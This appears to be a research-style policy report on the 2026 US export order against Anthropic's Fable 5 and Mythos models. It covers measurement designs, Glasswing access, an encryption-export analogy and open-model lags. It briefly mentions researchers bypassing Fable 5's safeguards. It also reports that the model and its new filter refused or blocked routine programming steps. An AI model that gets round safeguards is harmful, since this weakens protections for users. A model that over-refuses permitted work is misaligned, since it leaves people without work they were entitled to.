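Lutnick's letter gave no factual explanation for the order. He cited a legal provision on military intelligence. Reuters reported that Lutnick was worried about exploitation by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026).

The best-documented trigger for the order is a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic accepts this finding but disputes its importance, because in Anthropic's own tests several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Axios reports that, according to the administration, Anthropic failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

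Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. Kessler also said that BIS had not consulted other departments and did not have to. Four House members had already written to Lutnick, in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), to request the technical evaluations and ask whether other public models had the same capability.

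A second explanation is that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and officials feared it would copy the model by distillation. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that this account rests on a single source and that Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

Hoefer sets out two standards a government could use to justify such an order. It could restrict a model only if the model adds to what attackers can already do with other tools, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous capability. Anthropic relies on the first standard in its defence. If its tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, who could switch to another model. The best argument for the second standard is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

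Neither explanation for the order has anything to do with how productive ordinary users were, so the order is a reasonable natural experiment for studying output. It is less suitable for studying safety. If officials acted because of an intrusion already under way, the number of incidents might have fallen after 12 June even without the order, and researchers comparing incidents before and after that date would wrongly attribute the fall to the order.

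The clearest change in safety came from the new filter. Anthropic says it blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also stops harmless requests more often during routine programming. The filter now applies to Fable 5 users in every country.

### What is exported, and when

Export law is easiest to apply when an object or file moves from one party to another. A company that emails a controlled design to Brazil, for example, exports it at the moment of transfer. But Fable 5's weights stayed on its operators' computers while customers abroad sent questions and received answers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, concludes that access to a capability crosses the border without possession of the technology.

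Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The provision he cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, but he applied it to every foreigner, a use for which Mayer Brown finds no precedent.

Anthropic may not be exporting the model itself when it lets a foreigner use it. US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but a user of Fable 5 sees neither its weights nor its source code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS also advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.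 A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think BIS lacks that power now.

The government could reply that access amounts to a release because a rival can distill the model by training its own on the answers. Harvard Law Review's essay finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though object code can also help an engineer reconstruct the source code.

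The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested instead that a single answer could count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. The export would happen when that answer reached the user, and a recipe or a business letter would not be controlled. But Lutnick's order applied to the models as a whole, before anyone had asked a question.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The legal uncertainty makes it hard for adopting countries to estimate the risk of another cut-off. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know BIS can limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the administration's voluntary process for new releases.

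### Why countries cannot be compared

A difference-in-differences study needs a comparison group that kept access, and no country did. On any given day the restriction applied to every country or to none, so researchers cannot separate its effect from that of anything else that happened to all countries at the same time.

Researchers could instead use differences in exposure. Let $E_i$ be the share of country $i$'s workers who used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June, and let $S_t$ equal 1 during the suspension. With the usual constants for each country ($\alpha_i$) and period ($\lambda_t$), they would then estimate

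$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \delta (E_i \times S_t) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

This tests whether output fell more where more people had adopted the model. But after only three days, $E_i$ mostly reflects who tries new tools immediately, and few firms anywhere could have come to depend on Fable 5. The estimate would also measure only the loss from switching to the next-best model.

The list of 26 June allows a comparison between listed and unlisted firms. However, Anthropic described the listed firms as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, and attackers are likely to target these more than other firms. If the listed firms also received GPT-5.6 that day, the comparison would mix the effects of the two models.

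Glasswing's foreign partners might make a better comparison group, because Anthropic had chosen them for the same programme. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating their access to Mythos 5. If some had used the model before 12 June, researchers could compare the number of software flaws they fixed with the number fixed by similar American partners that regained access on 26 June. This would measure the model's value to defenders. However, flaws often take weeks to appear in public records, and the foreign partners' longer wait may have been too short to affect the number fixed.

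### Programmers who lost Fable 5

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, applied the exposure design to individual programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can label work with the model that helped write it. Hua found 297 developers on GitHub who had opened at least one pull request, or proposed code change, labelled with Fable 5 during the model's first three days. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Opus 4.8 scored 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding test.

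Hua measured the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Hua compared the suspension with the periods before and after it, when Fable 5 was available, and averaged the two differences. A steady upward trend would make the share lower before the suspension and higher after it, and averaging partly cancels the resulting errors.

Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% range from −1.4 to +4.3. Fable 5's share of the developers' Claude-labelled pull requests was 82.3% before the suspension, 0.9% during it and 26.9% in the two weeks after access returned. On average, then, access raised use by about 54 points, and the instrumental-variable ratio gives

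$$\frac{1.4}{0.54} \approx 2.6$$

points for each pull request that actually used the model. Hua's own estimate is 2.7, with a range from −2.6 to +8.0.

These results are good evidence against a large drop in the merge rate, but the rate had little room to rise. The developers already had about 93% of their pull requests merged before Fable 5 came out, so even a perfect model could have added only about 7 points. A gain of 4.3 points, at the top of the range, would have more than halved the share left unmerged. Authors had merged 95% of a sample of 2,019 pull requests themselves, so a merge mostly shows that the author was satisfied.

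Hua also compared the suspension with the two weeks before Fable 5 existed. Developers lacked the model in both periods, so the difference should be close to zero. The estimate was −2.6 points, with a range from −6.2 to +1.1. The range includes zero, but the estimate is larger than the main effect, so the gap between the two groups may change by more than the amount Hua was trying to detect even when access to the model stays the same.

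The amount of work did not fall either. The former Fable 5 users opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. Hua treats these figures with caution because they lack a reliable comparison group.

The model that returned also differed from the one Anthropic had withdrawn. Kilo, which makes a programming tool, ran 445 test sessions on launch day and found that Fable 5 refused a step or handed it to Opus in 88 of them. Anthropic says the filter added in July intervenes more often in routine programming, so part of Hua's "after" period covers a weaker product.

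When Italian programmers lost ChatGPT in 2023, their coding fell by about 6%, and they had fewer good substitutes than programmers had in 2026. The disturbance in 2026 was smaller, as one would expect if the loss depends mainly on how good the next-best model is. Hua's estimate pools developers from everywhere, so it cannot show whether programmers in adopting countries lost more than others.

### Where users went

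*Quantitative Analysis* examined traffic on OpenRouter, measured in tokens (the pieces of words that models process). The table shows the paper's weekly figures. Anthropic's traffic is its share multiplied by total traffic.

| Week in June 2026 | All traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's traffic (trillion tokens) | GLM's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 | 0% |
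| 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 | 0% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 | 6.7% |

Anthropic's traffic in the last week of June was more than a fifth higher than before Fable 5 came out, so the company kept growing, but more slowly than its rivals. The figures therefore don't fully support the article's conclusion that GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, took most of the share that Anthropic lost.

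The timing also suggests that the shutdown did not cause the rise. In the three days after it, traffic to the existing GLM-5.1 stayed below its early-June average. Traffic jumped on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and many users would presumably have tried a cheap new model even without the shutdown. GLM's reported starting share of zero is also doubtful, because the article's daily figures imply a share between 1% and 2%.

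Better data could show which models replace each other. Under the simplest economic model of choice, the logit, people who lose model $j$ spread over the others in proportion to popularity. If $s_j$ and $s_k$ are the shares of models $j$ and $k$, the fraction who move to model $k$ is

$$\frac{s_k}{1 - s_j}$$

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) used data ending in February 2026 to estimate a nested logit, a statistical model that groups similar products and allows more switching within a group. The main difficulty was that prices hardly changed, so there was little evidence of which products users regard as substitutes. The sudden removal of an AI model avoids that difficulty, and researchers could use daily data to check whether users switched to the models that the estimates predict.

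Hua's data suggest that many former Fable 5 users stayed with Anthropic. During the suspension, 74.6% of their pull requests named Opus 4.8. But the figure covers only work labelled as written with Claude, so it leaves out people who switched to another company's tool. Which model users switch to also matters for safety, because no developer monitors a downloaded open-weight model.

### Share prices

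Share prices could show what investors thought the order would cost. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) sorts American firms by how strongly their shares had responded to AI-related market movements over the previous 13 weeks. The most sensitive firms' shares did better than those of the least sensitive around 29 releases of frontier models. A similar study of the order could test whether shares of firms in adopting countries that had built products on Claude did worse than those of similar firms that had not.

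Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on a Friday, after American stock markets had closed, so their first reaction would have come on Monday 15 June, mixed with reactions to any other weekend news. There is also only one shutdown to study, whereas averaging 29 independent events reduces random noise by a factor of about 5.4, the square root of 29.

Researchers have a rough guide to what people expected from this order, which they lacked for the Diffusion Rule. *One Fable Was Capped, Thousands Will Bloom* reports that on 18 June, bettors on Polymarket put the chance that the government would lift the ban on foreigners by 30 June at about 25%. If investors had still put the chance at 25% on 30 June, lifting the ban would have restored about three quarters of the value they expected a continuing ban to destroy. But the partner list of 26 June had probably made them think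 the ban was more likely to be lifted.

A fall in price would mainly reflect investors' fear of a long ban or further orders, not the output lost in 18 days. It would also understate the harm if investors decided that all American models had become less dependable, because the comparison firms would have lost value too.

### Responses abroad

Most of the early responses were predictions. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote that businesses cannot rely on something a government could switch off. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics expected countries and companies to look for alternatives and thought open models would benefit. Both comments appear in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, which adds that Europeans were already worried about Washington using access to AI for political influence.

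During the suspension, the Chinese company 360 launched a model that its founder called China's version of Mythos, and the Japanese company Sakana AI released Fugu, which coordinates other models. Such systems normally take longer than 18 days to develop, so the order might explain the timing or marketing of the releases but probably not the decision to build them.

Evidence of changed behaviour is harder to find. The usage cap, extra charges and stricter filter could explain the low use of Fable 5 after its return as well as lost trust could. It would be more convincing if firms in adopting countries signed up second suppliers or installed open-weight models at a higher rate after June than before, and at a higher rate than American firms, which also lost the model but had less reason to fear an order aimed at foreigners.

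## Security in countries left out: export-grade encryption and Claude Mythos Preview

The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was probably too short to have a clear effect on security. In the 1990s the United States limited the strength of the encryption that companies could export. That restriction lasted for years, and researchers could still measure the weakness it had created long after the government relaxed it, though it is only an analogy for restrictions on AI. The limits on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, directly concern access to an AI model, but their effects on security are much harder to measure.

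### Short keys for foreigners

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so a key of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values and every extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. Exported software typically used 40-bit keys, which allow

$$2^{40} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}$$

possibilities. A computer that tries a billion keys a second would get through all of them in about 18 minutes. With a 128-bit key it would need about $10^{22}$ years.

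Websites use a second kind of encryption to agree on a secret key at the start of a connection. In RSA, one of the common methods, the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who works out the primes can break the encryption. Finding the primes is far quicker than trying every possible key, so RSA keys have to be longer than keys for the first kind of encryption. The export rules capped RSA keys at 512 bits, or about 155 decimal digits. Researchers first factored a number of that size in 1999, according to *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017). By 2015, factoring one took a few hours on rented computers.

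Longer keys are still a strong defence. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, estimate that going from 768 to 1024 bits multiplies the attacker's work by about 1,220. They write that only the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, was meant to be able to break the export keys. After twenty years of faster computers and better methods, many others could break them too.

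### Why the weak option survived

At the start of a secure connection, a browser and a website choose a type of encryption that both support. The 1999 standard for these connections, TLS 1.0, included export-grade options to comply with US law. The US government relaxed the rules in 2000, and the next version of the standard barred the weak options. But the code for them stayed in widely used software, and many operators left them on so that old programs could still connect. Many versions of Apache, a popular web server program, came with the same 512-bit number built in.

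Operators had little reason to remove support for weak encryption. A browser and a website normally use the strongest encryption they both support, so an unused weak option looked harmless.

In 2015 researchers found two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that let someone who controlled the network between a user and a website force their connection to use export-grade encryption, even though both supported something stronger. FREAK depended on bugs in browsers and other programs, and Logjam on a flaw in TLS itself. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for servers that would accept the weak RSA option, and Adrian and colleagues scanned for servers vulnerable to Logjam.

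| Servers | Exposed to FREAK, 3 March 2015 | Exposed to Logjam, early 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites among the million most popular | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| Servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 3.4% |
| All servers offering secure web connections | 26.3% | no figure |

Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) reported that 14.8% of mail servers using SMTP, the main protocol for carrying messages between servers, were also vulnerable to Logjam.

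By about 10 March, the share of servers with trusted certificates that were vulnerable to FREAK had fallen from 36.7% to 6.5%, while the share of the million most popular sites that were vulnerable had fallen only from 9.6% to 8.5%. The first figure probably fell further because most of the vulnerable servers with trusted certificates belonged to content delivery networks, companies such as Akamai that host copies of other firms' sites. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, reports that these companies were already removing the weak option. Each company ran many servers, so a few of them could fix a large number in days, while thousands of individual site owners had to make the change themselves.

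The scans counted exposed servers but did not measure how many users lost data. To exploit one, an attacker also needed a position on the network and, for FREAK, a victim with a vulnerable browser.

### Harm at home as well as abroad

In the 1990s the rules mainly weakened the security of foreigners, since Americans could use strong encryption. But American and foreign sites used the same standard and server software, so the weak option ended up in both. According to Green's post, the sites open to FREAK included those of the White House, the American tax authority and the NSA. Durumeric and colleagues also found the weak option on the sites of Itaú in Brazil, Axis Bank in India and Standard Bank in South Africa. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016), by one of the Logjam researchers, concludes that the rules weakened the design of the protocol enough to harm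 people with modern software.

The cause is easier to establish here than in most studies of restrictions. TLS contained the export-grade options because of the rules, so showing where they came from doesn't require a comparison country. Still, some operators would have run outdated encryption anyway. Many servers shared the same 1024-bit settings, which no export rule required, and Adrian and colleagues estimate that a government able to break the most common of these could eavesdrop on 18% of the million most popular secure sites.

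### Who could use Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside partners that got Mythos Preview at launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All are based in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was among the first foreign organisations to test the model.

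On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, which it did not list. The organisations included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that a few Indian organisations were among them, but their names are not public.

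Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Selecting partners by this measure is a sensible way to protect the most people quickly, but it favours global suppliers and large countries. A bank whose customers all live in a country of 50 million would fall short of that figure, even if its failure would halt most payments there.

The European Union's access took months to arrange. In June, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, already had the model. That report seems to have been premature. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, Anthropic proposed access in late May, and the US order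 of June complicated the months of negotiation that followed. The European Commission confirmed in September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

By then a newer version, Mythos 5.1, existed, but ENISA did not get it. The British institute did not get it either, according to Bloomberg's unnamed source. An organisation can therefore fall behind again each time the developer updates the model.

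American companies had an easier route. In August Payward, the parent company of the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, joined Glasswing and began using Mythos 5. It attributed its access to the US government's decision to let American organisations that run critical infrastructure use the model. The same month Anthropic widened access for defenders through security companies and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT.

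On 6 October Anthropic replaced Glasswing with a three-tier programme, and every tier includes Mythos 5.1. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that operators of critical infrastructure, open-source developers and researchers with a record of finding flaws can apply for the lowest tier. The highest tier is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic vets these organisations jointly with the US government. A foreign central bank may therefore need US government approval to get the version with the fewest restrictions.

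### Limits on GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it restricted the model's functions rather than who could use it. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety rules. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. The version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it planned to relax the safeguards for more defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

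A Kenyan hospital could therefore use Astra for translation or programming, but not for a thorough attack on its own network to find weak points. For that work, it is in much the same position as a hospital without Mythos.

### Found, reported and fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, says that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

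By October, the partners' total for April to July had reached at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to CNA. This counts flaws found, whether or not they were fixed. Anthropic, which sells the model, collected the figure in a survey of some partners and thinks the true number is at least five times higher.

The record is more detailed for open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. Openwall (2026), a computer security site, recorded the figures on Anthropic's public dashboard for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November. Both sets cover flaws found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

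| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one roughly tripled. Many of the November reports were too recent to expect a patch. The flaws reported by 22 May are a better test because developers had more than five months to fix them. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, only 39% of them had been patched by November. Developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some of the remaining reports may have been mistaken, since Anthropic sent many without an outside check.

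In May Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. This fits the low totals if the average covers only flaws that developers had already patched, which would leave out the slowest cases. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Flaws also wait in a queue before developers hear about them. By November the dashboard showed 37,966 candidates, a term that Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses for every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of those had gone to the developers. Other people had already reported some of the rest, but for many, Anthropic and the firms lacked the staff to write and send the reports.

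In an early check in June, VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, noted that Anthropic's public list had stayed at 27 fixed flaws for nearly three weeks, although Anthropic had reported 88 published advisories. Outsiders could therefore verify only a small part of the total. The short list is not evidence that the other flaws don't exist, because Anthropic withholds details until users have had time to update.

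Excluded countries still benefit from whatever patches are released. One of the published flaws was in DHIS2, open-source software that health ministries in many African and Asian countries use to manage their data. A ministry can install a fix for it without access to Mythos.

### The dispute over defenders' access

Anthropic argues that a limited release gives defenders time. In its May update, it said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model, and that releasing one without them would make attacks much cheaper. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. Until then, the companies that maintain the most widely used software could fix flaws that few attackers could find.

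The argument is strongest for software used worldwide. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the fix can protect a clinic in Ghana as well as a bank in New York. Each organisation given access also adds a place from which the model could leak, and some organisations guard against theft better than others.

Banks, hospitals and governments also depend on software that nobody else uses, such as a payment system written by a local contractor, and on networks their own staff have set up. No Glasswing partner will examine these. If attackers get a comparable model first, they will find the flaws before the owners do. Anthropic partly accepts this objection, since it says hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need access to the most advanced tools.

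Patches can increase the danger for organisations that are slow to install them, because attackers can use a patch to work out roughly where the flaw was. Giving software makers a head start helps these organisations only if they update in time.

The excluded organisations can still use public models, which can find many flaws. In three weeks, users of Claude Security, a product that then ran on the public model Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws. Excluded organisations therefore miss the flaws that only the better model would have found, and may take longer to find the rest. An organisation with no staff to fix flaws would gain little from either model.

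### Three times that decide the balance

How long a user is exposed to a flaw depends on three dates. Let $A$ be the day when attackers get an equivalent tool, $P$ the day when the software maker issues a patch, and $I$ the day when the user installs it. Assume that attackers with the tool find the flaw at once, and that all attackers can work out the flaw as soon as they see the patch. The number of days of exposure is then

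$$E = (I - P) + \max(0,\; P - A)$$

A staged release gives software makers a head start, which can shorten the time during which attackers have the tool and no patch exists. It does not shorten the delay in installing the patch.

A hypothetical hospital in a country without access runs a widely used database program and a booking system written by a local firm. Software makers get the model on day 0 and release a patch for the database on day 60, but the hospital does not install it until day 150. The hospital can find and fix the flaw in its booking system 60 days after it gets access to the model, so $P$ and $I$ are the same day for that system. Attackers get an equivalent tool on day 240 under a staged release, whereas a general release gives both the hospital and the attackers the model on day 0.

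| Days of exposure | General release on day 0 | Staged release, hospital gets access on day 300 | Staged release, hospital gets access on day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database program | 150 | 90 | 90 |
| Booking system | 60 | 120 | 0 |

If the hospital waits until day 300 for access, staged release shortens the database's exposure by 60 days and lengthens the booking system's by 60 days. Which matters more depends on what an attacker could do with each system. If the hospital gets access on day 180, both systems are exposed for less time than under a general release. In this example, staged release protects the booking system better than general release whenever the hospital gets the model before attackers do.

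Quicker installation would help under either policy. If the hospital installed the database patch after 10 days instead of 90, its exposure would fall from 90 days to 10 with staged release and from 150 to 70 with general release. Many hospitals delay updates because they have to test each change first or cannot easily switch off equipment, and access to a better model does not remove those obstacles.

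The example assumes that attackers can exploit a patch just as quickly without the new model. If they would need several weeks without it, staged release saves more. But a general release might lead to earlier patches, because more people would be searching for flaws and writing fixes, and that would reduce the advantage of a staged release.

The real timetable is only partly known. ENISA got access about five months after the first partners, and before Anthropic expected rival models to appear. But ENISA's tests do not by themselves fix the systems of Europe's hospitals. CAISI estimated that a leading Chinese model trailed the frontier by about eight months. If hacking skill lags by as much as general ability, an equivalent to Mythos Preview would arrive around December 2026. Only 629 of 5,087 reported open-source flaws had been patched a month earlier, so attackers who got such a model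 in December would still find plenty to exploit.

### Data that could test this

Researchers could measure exposure directly, as the 2015 teams did. Scans of public servers can often detect which version of a program each one runs, so weekly scans by country would show how long users take to install a patch. Combining these scans with the dates of patches would give $P$ and $I$ for many flaws. Scans cannot reach internal networks, such as a hospital's, so researchers would need records from the organisations that run them.

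$A$ is harder to find because attackers do not disclose their tools. Researchers can test new open-weight models on known flaws to find the latest date at which a given level of skill could have become available to any attacker. Attackers might have had it earlier through a stolen or private model.

To estimate the effect of exclusion on incidents, researchers could use the difference between shared and local software. Let $\Delta L$ be the change in successful intrusions through an organisation's own systems, and $\Delta S$ the change in those through widely used software. With $X$ for excluded organisations and $M$ for admitted ones, the estimate is

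$$(\Delta L_X - \Delta S_X) - (\Delta L_M - \Delta S_M)$$

Excluded organisations should be harmed mainly through their own systems, because everyone can install the patches for shared software. Subtracting the change for shared software from the change for organisations' own systems removes the effect of a general rise in attacks on one group, as long as that rise affects both kinds of software equally. Organisations admitted in June could be compared with similar ones that had to wait until October, but the June group may also attract more attackers.

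The count should come from investigations that date the first intrusion rather than from detected attacks, because a better model also helps its users notice intruders. If a bank with access detects 8 of 10 intrusions and a bank without access detects 5 of 20, the second will look safer despite having twice as many intrusions. Intruders may also stay hidden for months, so attacks made possible by an early lack of access could appear in the records only after access has widened. Insurance claims, hospital shutdowns and compulsory reports of data breaches depend less on detection tools because the damage is often visible, but they miss espionage, which victims may never notice.

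Even a good incident count rarely shows whether the attacker used AI. It also leaves out attacks that failed because someone had already fixed the flaw, and preventing attacks this way is the main benefit Glasswing is supposed to bring.

### How far AI access resembles encryption

In both cases, shared software carries the effects of a restriction across borders. Export-grade encryption spread a weakness from products meant for foreigners to American government sites. Glasswing mostly spreads a benefit, because the partners' patches reach users who never had the model. But flaws that remain in an excluded country's systems can also hurt Americans, for example if attackers compromise a foreign supplier and use it to get into its American customers' systems.

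The American government restricted encryption by requiring a weaker product, whereas Anthropic did not make anyone's software less secure when it withheld Mythos Preview. The closest parallel in AI would be a version of a model for foreign users that was worse at spotting security flaws. Programmers abroad might then write less secure code, and some of it would end up in products that Americans use. Astra's refusals could have a similar but milder effect if they stop programmers from checking their own work, but the refusals apply to American customers too.

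The two technologies also differ in what a hostile user can do with them. Criminals can use strong encryption to hide their messages from the police, but not to break into a hospital's computers. A model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so there is a better case for restricting it, at least until the main software makers have had time to respond.

Export-grade encryption still left servers open to attack fifteen years after the US government relaxed its export rules, because each server owner had to switch it off separately. Anthropic can give a hospital access to Mythos in a day, but the flaws that the hospital could not look for before then will stay in its systems until someone finds and fixes them.

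## Turning to Chinese open-weight models

A hospital or company that cannot get an American frontier model can often download a Chinese one, so it loses only the advantages the American model has over the Chinese one. The evidence on these substitutes comes from AI models themselves, but little of it measures economic output or security incidents in adopting countries.

### What a lag of a few months costs

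Suppose the best substitute is as good as the frontier was $m$ months ago. If $V(t)$ is the value to a user of the best model at date $t$, the restriction costs that user a fraction

$$\frac{V(t) - V(t-m)}{V(t)}$$

of what the frontier model is worth. If the value doubles every year, this equals $1 - 2^{-m/12}$, so a lag of four months costs 21% and a lag of eight months costs 37%. For a task on which newer models add only 10% a year, such as drafting routine letters, a four-month lag costs about 3%. These growth rates are invented, but they show why the same lag can matter a great deal to a software company and hardly at all to a school. Switching has one-off costs too, because users have to test the new model and adapt any software they built around the old one.

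### How far open models trail

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the open model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. It then looked back to the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores.

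That rule favors open models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). On scores alone, it was therefore more than six months behind by late May. Epoch says the average lag would also be six months if catching up required an open model to score strictly higher than the closed one.

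Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. The index also leaves out models without enough public results, and leading companies don't always release their best models.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the first problem. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June and said it was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. But CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. The table shows some of CAISI's scores, in per cent.

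| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (programming, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| ExploitBench (attacking known software flaws) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME (school mathematics contest) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

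A student using GLM-5.2 for science and mathematics questions would have been at almost no disadvantage, at least in English, but a programmer could have been at a large one. Harder questions might also reveal differences between models that score near 100%.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was seven months older.

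The simulated network had no active defenders, so the results do not show how often an attack on a well-protected company would succeed. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the measured lag is probably slightly too long. It warned that the result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview in April.

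Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.3 in August. Anthropic reported that it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up on that test in four months, sooner than Anthropic had predicted in June. But the security firm Irregular found that it completed only three of 13 multi-stage attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

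Evaluators also disagree about GLM-5.3's overall lag in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months, while The Straits Times reports that NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, estimates about 4 months.

| Evaluator | Open model | Ability tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day | General | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) |
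| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

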